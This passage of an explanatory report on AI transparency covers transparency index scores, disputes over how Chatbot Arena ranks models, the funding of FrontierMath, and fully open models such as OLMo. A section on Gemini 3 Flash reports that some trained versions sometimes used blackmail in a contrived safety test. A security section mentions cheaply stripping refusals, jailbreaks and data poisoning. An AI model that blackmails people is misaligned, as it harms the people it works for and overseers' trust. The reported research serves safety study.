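DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download their models, yet all three scored below 35. Releasing the weights earns one point directly, and companies that do so also tend to disclose more about the model's design. Each of the three earned three of the four possible points for design, while Google and OpenAI earned none. But most of the index covers information that nobody can get from the weights. All three companies disclosed the size of their training data but not which languages or subjects it covered. DeepSeek and Alibaba earned nothing for usage data, impact or monitoring after release.

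Developers cannot see what people do with downloaded copies of their models. This explains only some of the missing usage data, because these companies also run their own chatbots and can see how people use them. Wan and colleagues add that they may have missed some Chinese disclosures, although a Chinese speaker did an extra search, and that some indicators may reflect American ideas of how companies and governments work together.

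IBM and AI21 Labs also release weights, and scored 95 and 66. Both sell mainly to businesses, which take on legal risks when they build on a model, so they have reason to ask where its data came from. Writer also sells to businesses, and it scored 72 without releasing its weights. A developer's customers seem to affect its score at least as much as whether it releases weights, although Amazon has a similar business and scored 39.

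The gap between open weights and open information persists in newer models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

### Why the largest companies cluster in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that works on AI safety, and all five scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. Large companies can also afford staff to write usage and privacy policies, which earn points, but they guard information about how they build their models. The researchers know of no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

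Anthropic and OpenAI had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Anthropic earned all but two of the points that OpenAI did. Meta had a similar total, but its pattern of disclosure was less like those of the other four members.

The incentives that Wan and colleagues describe are plausible, but these companies may also have more to lose from disclosure. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly every question and stay in business, but IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model costs. OpenAI or Google would probably give away much more to competitors by answering the same questions.

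### Objections and replies

The most detailed criticism appeared soon after the first edition. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023), which the open-source research group EleutherAI also published, argued that the index measured how well a company had documented a commercial product. Lambert, Gyges and their colleagues had a stake in the argument because they or their institutions had worked on BLOOM-Z, a research model they thought the index had scored unfairly.

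Critics of the index pointed out that GPT-4 had earned half the available points for its methods and basic properties, even though OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about how it built the model. Access to the weights and training data, which researchers need to verify a developer's claims, was worth only three points in total. Companies could also earn points by writing about the harm their models might do, which the critics compared to calling a gun company more transparent because it hands out pamphlets about firearm injuries.

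They also called the index a "pay-to-win game", because a large company could hire people to write something about every indicator without changing how it behaved, while a small research group could not. In 2023, 82 of the indicators had each been satisfied by at least one company, so a company could reach 82 points by copying what others did.

The index's creators replied to some of this in correspondence with the critics. They said that developers who release weights can earn points on six indicators, but the critics found that GPT-4 had earned five of those six even though its weights were secret. The critics also complained that BLOOM-Z had lost points on questions about user data that its developers never collected. The creators answered that a developer could earn those points by stating that it collected no such data.

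The 2025 edition does more to address the objections. Wan and colleagues concede that earlier editions gave points for disclosures that were not useful, so they tightened the rules. A company that rents its computers can earn the point for energy use by saying that it does not have the figure and naming the supplier that does.

The index's developers also acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts into reporting. They defend the index partly as a way to encourage that effort, and AI21 Labs' rise from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025 gives them some support. Effort spent on a report is much more useful when it makes new facts public, as it did in 2024, than when it produces another general policy.

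The harder objection is that the researchers score a company's statements without checking whether they are true. Requiring code and prompts helps, because outsiders can then repeat a test, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published enough for others to repeat their tests of a model's abilities, and only IBM did so for risks. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Readers also have to trust the scorers to be impartial. The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with Google and IBM, and one of the lead researchers joined Google after the team finalised the 2025 scores. Wan and colleagues disclose these ties, which they say did not affect the results.

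### What voluntary promises are worth

Google had publicly committed to releasing safety documents for its models. When it published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 late, British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept that commitment. The commitment was voluntary, so the lawmakers had little power to enforce it.

Meta never published a technical report for Llama 4, although it had published a detailed one for Llama 2. It released a shorter model card that gave the hours of chip time used for training and an estimate of the resulting greenhouse gas emissions, 1,999 tons. Outsiders could therefore learn something about the resources used to train Llama 4, but much less about how Meta trained it or what it trained the model to refuse.

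Companies have also been slow to show that they are keeping other promises. Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to protect their models' weights from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were protecting the weights, according to an earlier review that Wan and colleagues cite. In the 2025 index, 8 of the 13 companies described their security measures, some of them for the first time because the researchers had asked. The comparison is rough because the two groups of companies differ, but companies seem to have disclosed more when they were asked a specific question and publicly scored on it than when they had only made a general promise.

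## Public benchmarks and leaderboards shaped by the companies they rank

A benchmark is a set of tasks for comparing AI models, and a leaderboard ranks models by their results. Anyone can read a ranking without knowing how a company built its model, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies points for publishing their results. Public tests may only partly make up for corporate secrecy, though, because a company can fund a test, obtain its questions or try dozens of versions of a model on it, and the public may see only the final score.

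### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. They later renamed it LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. According to Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, investors were using the site's scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment by April 2025.

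Ranking models by the share of votes they win would be unfair to those that faced strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength π and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

If one model has a strength of 3 and another a strength of 1, the first should win 75% of their battles. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. This works even for two models that have never battled each other, as long as a chain of battles through other models connects them. Arena then converts the strengths to a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning and a 10-point lead means about 51%.

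### Testing many versions and publishing one

The method works only if the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that they were not, based on an analysis of two million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Several members of the team worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and they began investigating because one of its models seemed to appear less often than closed models.

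Researchers studying the Arena leaderboard found that some companies were testing several unreleased versions of a model under code names and publishing only the best result. Between January and March 2025 they traced 27 such versions to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. They could not see the private versions' scores, so they could not measure how much any company had gained.

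A company gains an advantage by publishing only its best score, even when all the versions it tests are equally good. Each score is partly luck because it comes from a limited number of votes. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and each score has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 10 points. The largest of ten random errors averages 1.54 standard errors, so the company can expect its best score to be about 15 points above the versions' true level. The expected excess is about 6 points with two versions and about 20 with 27, but zero for a competitor that submits a single model.

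Real versions also differ in quality, so part of the gain may be genuine. If the true scores of the ten versions also varied by about 10 points, the winner would score about 22 points above the average version, with roughly half of that gap due to quality and half to luck.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was statistical noise. That is true, but a company still benefits from the noise if it can publish the higher of two scores.

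The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. In the researchers' simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten versions. Arena objected that the result depended on how much the simulated versions varied, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above also gives about 11 points if the standard error is about 5 points instead of 10. A model with an 11-point lead wins only about 52% of battles, but that lead can still move it up several places where scores are close.

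Arena added that the error disappears as new people vote. If the original votes still count, an equal number of new ones would halve the error. At the time, Arena published a score once a model had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing. The score that journalists and investors saw at launch could therefore come entirely from the votes that led the company to pick that version.

### The Llama 4 Maverick ranking

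In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. Arena's leaderboard ranked a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. People who downloaded Maverick because of its ranking did not get the version that voters had rated.

In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could judge the answers. It also added the downloadable version to the site and promised to update its rules.

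Because the weights were public, Arena could run the released version itself and rank it separately. A mismatch between the version Arena tests and the version customers use is harder to catch with a closed model, because the company runs both.

### Who gets the users' questions

Companies also collect data by entering their models in Arena. When Arena sends a question to a model on a company's own servers, the company can keep it. According to Singh and colleagues, a developer whose model someone else hosted could request only 20% of the data from its model's battles. Companies received more questions if they had more models on the site or if Arena showed their models more often. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all battles, while no model from Reka, a small start-up, ever exceeded 3.3%.

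The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models had together received 29.7% and 41 fully open models 8.9%. Arena said that it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also complained that the researchers had put the share of open models at 8.8%, when Arena said the true figure was 40.9%. Most of this dispute is about definitions, because the paper's figures for open-weight and fully open models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

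To measure how much the data helped, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model, each on a different mixture of examples. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. OpenAI's GPT-4o, used in place of human voters, compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

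| Training examples from Arena | Battles won on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training a model on Arena data more than doubled its share of battles won on ArenaHard, a fixed test without human voters, but did not improve its general knowledge. Arena replied that such a test provides little information about the real leaderboard. ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, but the correlation might be weaker for a model trained specifically on this kind of question. The experiment is good evidence that the data helps, but weaker evidence of how much it would raise a model's rank on the site. It also does not show that any company trained on the data, although the researchers thought it likely.

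Old questions are especially useful because people keep asking them. In the sample that Cohere received, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January, so a company with December's questions already had part of January's test.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on the questions people asked while it was active. English questions fell from over 80% in 2023 to nearly half by early 2025, so a retired model that was good at Russian would have missed the chance to benefit from this shift. Retirement affected 89% of fully open models and 80% of closed ones, a fairly small difference.

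### What Arena changed

Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, that it had helped Cohere test nine in the first months of 2025, and that its rules had been public since March 2024. The rules, published by LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, do describe anonymous tests whose results go privately to the developer. But Arena promised to say explicitly that developers could test several versions, which suggests that the old rules had not made this clear.

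The researchers made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy, adopts one of them fully:

| Recommendation | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Only the developer receives the results of private tests |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire closed and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
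| Favour battles that most reduce uncertainty about the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances of selection, with some adjustments |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

Arena, then called LMArena, also began marking a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* applied a similar label to any model tested anonymously, but no longer specified how many new votes were enough. A developer that launches a model on Arena before its general release must now confirm in writing that the Arena and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

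Arena has also published its scoring code and part of its data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation on the votes it releases, but they cannot tell how many versions a company tried. Arena could fix much of this by printing that number beside each score. Readers could then estimate how much of a score might be luck, without companies having to reveal how their rejected versions performed.

Any new rule would now affect Arena's own customers. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and by June 2026 revenue from this service was running at $100 million a year, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Some of the companies that Arena ranks are also its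 backers, according to TechCrunch's *Equity podcast* (2026), which asked Arena's founders how they could stay neutral.

Arena now has a financial reason not to annoy AI developers, who would probably dislike a rule that made them publish every score. None of this shows that Arena changes scores to please anyone. It also sells to businesses that use the rankings to choose a model, and they would have little use for rankings they did not trust.

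### Who paid for FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that it kept unpublished so that companies could not train on them. On 20 December OpenAI announced a new model, o3, which it said had solved 25% of the problems. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

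More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for the FrontierMath benchmark. A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to how little they had known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to discuss the problems even by email. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

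Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its arrangement with OpenAI, which had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except that Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to a set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

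Replying to the post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the secrecy had been a mistake. The contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it could have told all the contributors that an AI company was paying, but had told only some. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they started work, and to tell the public as well.

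Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. One of the mathematicians was not reassured, because outsiders might have no way to check and developers often train on test data without noticing. Other readers pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on them. It could run the benchmark on many small experimental models, see which changes helped, and use those changes in its next large model. Other companies would have to wait for Epoch AI to score their finished models.

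The 50 withheld solutions would allow a fairer test, but they were not ready when OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote after the launch that the set was still in development and that Epoch AI had not yet verified the 25% score, though the mathematician personally believed it. The public therefore had no independent confirmation of the announced score, and OpenAI owned the test.

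### Why outsiders cannot check for contamination

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, often happens by accident, as it did with GPT-4 and BIG-bench. Developers collect text from much of the internet, and people post test questions there.

Outsiders cannot search the training data, so they rely on indirect signs. They can give a model the first half of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word, or compare its results on old and new questions. But a model may have learned from a translation or paraphrase that it cannot recite, and the new questions may be harder. These tests can reveal some contamination but not rule it out.

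*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have documented contamination across widely used benchmarks. It recommends replacing questions as often as every month, generating some during the test, and keeping others under strict access controls outside the frontier companies.

### The price of secret questions

Keeping a test's questions secret protects it from contamination but makes it harder to check. Outsiders cannot see whether the questions are ambiguous, whether the official answers are correct or whether the topics suit one company's model. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) treats Arena and the data company Scale AI as "private evaluators" because each hides part of its process. Readers can find mistakes in a fully public benchmark, but companies can also train on its answers.

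Test questions are also hard to keep secret. To test a closed model, an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could save them. OpenAI offers some customers a service that does not keep their data, but an evaluator who uses it still has to trust the company.

A reasonable compromise is to keep current questions secret and publish them once they are retired, so that others can check their quality. Evaluators can also publish their scoring code, have independent experts review the hidden questions, and name everyone who has seen them. Disclosing who paid for a test is even easier and doesn't help anyone cheat. With that disclosure, OpenAI would still have had access to FrontierMath, but the mathematicians could have considered its funding when deciding whether to take part, and readers could have treated the first o3 score more cautiously.

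Regularly replacing questions costs money, however. One LessWrong reader estimated that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch AI says it approached several possible funders before reaching its agreement with OpenAI. Sarma and colleagues want governments and charities to pay for more of this work, which would give evaluators an alternative to taking money from the companies they test.

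## Fully open models such as OLMo

Outsiders can search a model's training data for test questions only if the developer publishes the data, and few developers do. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes the training data for its OLMo models, along with almost everything else that goes into them. Researchers have used these fully open models to study how training produces a model's abilities and flaws. But OLMo models are much smaller and weaker than frontier models, so the results may not apply to the models most people use.

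### What a fully open release contains

OLMo's forerunner was Pythia, a set of models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. EleutherAI trained models of several sizes on the same data in the same order and saved copies of each one, called checkpoints, along the way. Researchers could see how a model changed during training and what difference its size made. Pythia is weak by current standards. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that Pythia's largest model does about as well as guessing on the general-knowledge test MMLU.

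Olmicro, which Ai2 released on 30 November 2026, is the newest member of the OLMo family and follows Pythia's approach. It has five models, ranging from 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, and 1,707 checkpoints. OLMo 3.1 Think, from December 2025, is larger, with 32 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists what Ai2 released with that generation. In the table, "post-training" means the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and answer questions.

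| | OLMo 3 | Typical open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Yes |
| Weights from before post-training | Yes | Often, but not for Qwen 3 32B |
| Main training data | About 6 trillion tokens, plus the larger pool they came from | No |
| Post-training data | Yes | No |
| Checkpoints | From every stage | No |
| Code for preparing data and training | Yes | No |
| Training logs | Yes | No |

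The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry records that Ai2 has released and documented the main training data. Apertus, from Swiss public institutions, and Marin, which began at Stanford, publish similar material. Nvidia's Nemotron models are a borderline case because Nvidia withholds some of the data. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, places them partway along a spectrum of openness, while Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, count them as fully open.

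### Tracing a skill to training text

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, wanted to know which texts had taught OLMo 3 to interpret people's feelings and intentions. They estimated how much each document had helped the model to answer a test question. In its simplest form, the estimate is

influence ≈ g(document) · g(answer),

where g is a gradient, which shows how training on a piece of text would change each of the model's weights. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, and training on the document makes the answer more likely.

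Estimates for single documents are too noisy to be useful, so the team combined them. It sampled 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in OLMo 3's training data, sorted them into 576 categories by topic and format, and gave each category a score for each of four tests, two of reasoning and two of knowledge.

Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reports that on SocialIQA, a test about everyday social situations, the model relied unusually heavily on literature, customer support and question-and-answer threads. On the other three tests, it relied more on technical documentation and science writing. One of those tests covered social science, so the model seems to draw on different texts for facts about society than for understanding people.

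The researchers then made the model "unlearn" the most influential documents in the literature category. Its SocialIQA score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. Matlin and colleagues call this only "partial causal validation". The sample covered less than half a percent of the documents, and a model that unlearns a text may still differ from one that never read it.

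With black-box access, the team could have measured the SocialIQA score but could not have connected it to any training text. With the weights, the team could also have calculated gradients, but it would still have had to guess which documents the model was trained on.

### Following a model through training

Researchers at EleutherAI used Pythia to study memorisation. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. Because they knew the order of the training data, they could check whether the model memorised more from the beginning or the end of training. The order made little difference, so a developer cannot protect sensitive text simply by moving it to a different point in training.

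Checkpoints also let researchers see when a skill develops. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) compares 27 Pythia checkpoints, 12 of them from the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and 42 checkpoints from OLMo 3. Someone with access only to the finished model cannot tell whether a skill appeared early, late or gradually.

### Finding harmful examples in the data

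In preference training, a model sees two answers to the same question and learns to favour the one labelled as better. A dataset may contain hundreds of thousands of these pairs, and nobody can predict their combined effect just by reading them. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this effect for Dolci, the preference data that Ai2 released with OLMo 3. Most of the team works at Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models.

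Researchers used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, such as refusing a request or discussing religion. For each pair of answers in the training data, they measured which features were stronger in the preferred answer and predicted that training would strengthen them. Then they trained a model on the data and compared its answers before and after training. Their predictions for the whole dataset accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the features changed. Predictions about particular kinds of question accounted for 58%, perhaps because many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

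Some of Dolci's preferred answers complied with harmful requests that the rejected answers discouraged. After training, the model refused such requests less often in a test. The method also revealed changes that people would be unlikely to test for. For example, Ai2 reports that the model became more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish.

According to Ai2, this happened to OLMo, but Bhalla and colleagues got the 90% and 58% figures by training Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B on Ai2's data. Their work therefore depended more on open data than on a fully open model. A customer testing the finished model might have noticed that it refused less often, but could not have found the training examples responsible.

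Finding training examples that seem to cause a behaviour is easier than fixing the behaviour. Rosser and Lee removed examples that seemed to teach OLMo habits such as using bold text, leaning liberal or telling users "your feelings are valid", but most of the habits hardly changed when they retrained the model. Goodfire had more success reducing harmful answers that had emerged during OLMo 2's preference training. It ranked the training pairs by how likely they were to have caused the problem, then retrained the model after either removing the top 30,000 or swapping their labels so that the model learned to prefer the other answer.

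### Whether the findings hold for frontier models

The best evidence comes from a frontier developer. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* describes experiments on Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, using OLMo 3's published data. The researchers took 10,000 of the questions that Ai2 had used in post-training, collected several sets of answers to them, and trained an unfinished version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

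When another Gemini model had written the answers, Flash often denied that the year was 2026, and it sometimes used blackmail in a highly contrived test. Both behaviours largely disappeared when the researchers used Ai2's original answers, which came from two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The questions were the same, so the answers must have caused most of the difference.

The researchers then looked at the 734 questions for which either answer mentioned a date. Swapping in Ai2's answers to those questions removed the confusion about the year, but deleting the questions had almost no effect. Rosser and Lee's result for OLMo therefore held for Gemini too. This may be because the remaining examples teach a milder form of the same behaviour, while a replacement answer teaches a different one. The two studies were not fully independent, because Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind supervised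 Rosser and Lee.

In the same experiments, OLMo, a small model, did not blackmail anyone, probably because it was not capable enough to notice the opportunity. Someone who studied only OLMo would therefore have had no blackmail to investigate. In a separate post, Google DeepMind reports that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour comes from its early training and from the stage in which it imitates sample answers, but warns that this may not be true of other companies' models.

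Predicting a larger model's skills from those of smaller models can work when the difference in size is small. Ai2 fitted a trend to the scores of the four smaller Olmicro models and predicted the largest model's score of 56.5 to within 0.3 points. The largest model was only about twice the size of the next one down, so the result provides little evidence about predictions for models hundreds of times larger.

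The evidence suggests that findings about how data shapes behaviour are more likely to carry over to frontier models than findings about what models can or will do. However, only frontier developers can check most of the findings about data, because doing so requires training a frontier model on altered data.

### Cost and capability

Training OLMo 3 Think occupied a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips for about 56 days. At $2 per chip-hour, Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million:

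1,024 chips × 56 days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $2.75 million.

This figure leaves out salaries, earlier research and the extra training that produced version 3.1. Even so, frontier models cost billions of dollars to train, at least several hundred times as much. The cluster time comes to about 1.4 million chip-hours, less than a fifth of the 7.38 million that Meta reported for Llama 4.

Training a model takes roughly six calculations per weight for each training token. For OLMo 3's 32 billion weights and roughly 5.8 trillion tokens, this gives 1.1 × 10²⁴ calculations. The threshold in California's law on frontier models is 10²⁶, about 90 times as many.

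Universities can afford to repeat some of the smaller projects. The main training of the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and the largest takes about a week on 128. In October 2026, Ai2 also released software for training larger models, but users still have to pay for the chips. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities should stop trying to compete at the frontier and concentrate on judging whether research is sound. Universities can examine every part of a fully open model, but they don't have the same access to the commercial systems that most need examining.

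At its own size, OLMo is competitive. Ettinger and colleagues tested it against other models that anyone can download:

| Model | Type | Competition maths (AIME 2025) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Advanced science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 Think 32B | Fully open | 78.1 | 83.3 | 57.5 |
| Apertus 70B | Fully open | 0.1 | 9.7 | 27.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Open-weight | 70.9 | 90.2 | 67.3 |

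Apertus does not reason at length before answering, which probably explains much of its low maths score. In a fairer comparison of the models before post-training, OLMo 3 still beat both Apertus and Marin.

Open models are 2 to 5 months behind the best closed ones, according to a Hugging Face report from autumn 2026 that AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* summarises. That figure covers all open models, the strongest of which are open-weight. Fully open models are further behind. In December 2025 OLMo 3.1 was roughly level with Qwen 3 32B, which had come out eight months earlier and was not the largest Qwen 3 model. Olmicro is far smaller than OLMo 3.1, and Ai2 built it for research rather than to catch up.

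### Copyright and training data

Publishing training data makes a developer easier to sue, because anyone can search the data for a copyrighted book or personal information and prove that the developer used it. A company that trained on the same book in secret is harder to catch, although people can sometimes get a closed model to repeat its training text. Zingg and colleagues report that legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less data. Laws that require companies to describe their training data do not require them to release it.

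Some developers publish most but not all of their data. Others publish a list of links, but the linked pages can change or disappear. The books section of RedPajama, a public dataset, is no longer available, and the licence for a collection of Finnish news has changed.

A developer can also train only on data that it is willing to publish. Apertus's developers removed pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, including pages collected before the owner opted out. They also used a training method that makes a model less likely to repeat long passages word for word. These measures reduce the legal risk, but courts may not consider them sufficient. Training only on publishable data may also weaken the model, since high-quality private data improves performance and its owners rarely want it published.

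### DeepSeek-R1's peer review

DeepSeek was partly open about R1, its reasoning model. It released the weights in January 2025 and submitted a paper to *Nature*, which published it that September after eight outside experts had reviewed it. R1 was the first major language model to go through peer review.

In response to the reviewers' questions, DeepSeek added information about its training data, its safety tests and its efforts to keep test questions out of training. It also revealed that turning its base model into R1 had cost $294,000 in computing. That excludes the cost of the base model, for which Ettinger and colleagues cite a figure of $5.576 million.

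Reviewers also asked whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said it had not done so deliberately, but that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. *Nature* published the reviewers' reports and DeepSeek's replies.

DeepSeek released samples of its post-training data but kept the full training data and the training code secret. The reviewers could ask for explanations and judge whether they were plausible, but could not search the data to check them. Other laboratories have since succeeded with similar training methods, which makes DeepSeek's account of its method more believable but does not establish where the data came from. Peer review of this kind is still useful, and a closed developer would give up much less by agreeing to it than by publishing everything.

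### The security objection

Zingg and colleagues argue that the usual safety argument for open-source software, that somebody will find the flaws if enough people look, works poorly for AI, although people often apply it to open models. All four work at ETH Zurich, which helped develop the open model Apertus, so they have no obvious reason to play down the benefits of openness.

Anyone can rebuild an open-source program from its code and check that the result matches the version they downloaded. But training a model twice on the same data usually produces different weights, and few outsiders can afford to try. Users of a fully open model therefore have to trust that the published weights came from the published data. Researchers have made training verifiable for models with about a billion weights, but not for frontier models.

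The published parts of a fully open model can be hard to connect, as a mismatch in OLMo 2 shows. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) notes that the main published version of the smallest OLMo 2 model differs from the checkpoint that, according to Ai2's description, should have produced it. Nothing suggests bad intent, and outsiders could spot the difference only because Ai2 had published both.

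Each part of an open release can help both attackers and defenders:

| What is public | Help for attackers | Help for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | They can cheaply remove a model's refusals and find stronger jailbreaks, some of which work on other models | Researchers can look for weaknesses inside the model, and users know that the model they run is the one they tested |
| Training data | They can see where safety training was thin | Researchers can search for test questions and hazardous or personal information |
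| Code and methods | They can design harmful data to get past the developer's filters | Reviewers can find malicious code or suspicious choices about the order of the data |

Openness does little to expose a model that someone has deliberately "poisoned" with harmful training data. A few documents can be enough, and an attacker can disguise them among billions of others. Flaws in a model are also harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software, because retraining is expensive, cheaper repairs are unreliable, and an attacker can keep using an old copy. Zingg and colleagues conclude that openness currently favours attackers in the case of jailbreaks.

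Their paper reviews existing experiments and runs no new ones. The evidence is strongest for weights, since many studies have shown that people can remove a model's refusals at low cost. There is less evidence for data and code. The paper cites some evidence that attackers benefit from them, but does not measure how much more dangerous full openness is than releasing weights alone.

The risk that matters for a project like OLMo is the danger it adds to what is already public. Companies already release the weights of more capable models, so a criminal gains little from OLMo's. Publishing the data and code probably adds less risk than publishing the weights, and the studies that traced behaviour to its source could not have been done without them. A fully open model at the frontier would be a much harder case, because its weights could give attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere.

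## Estimating computing power from public records

Outsiders can study OLMo's training data only because Ai2 chose to publish it. Computing power is harder to keep secret than training data, because AI chips need huge buildings, a lot of electricity and billions of dollars, all of which leave public records. The Foundation Model Transparency Index found that most companies disclose little about their computing power. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, uses public records to estimate what they leave out and publishes the results for free.

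### From satellite images to megawatts

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database begins with finding the sites. Researchers learned from the *New York Times*, for example, that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. They searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of newly cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Cooling equipment outside the building, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse.

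Free satellite images are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and finish the roofs. Epoch AI buys more detailed images to count the cooling units and the fans on them. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can draw. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to learn how capacity depends on the type of unit, the number and width of its fans, and the space it takes up. It then calculates:

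IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the most electricity the computing equipment can use. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The whole site, including cooling, usually needs 1.2 to 1.4 times the IT power.

Researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

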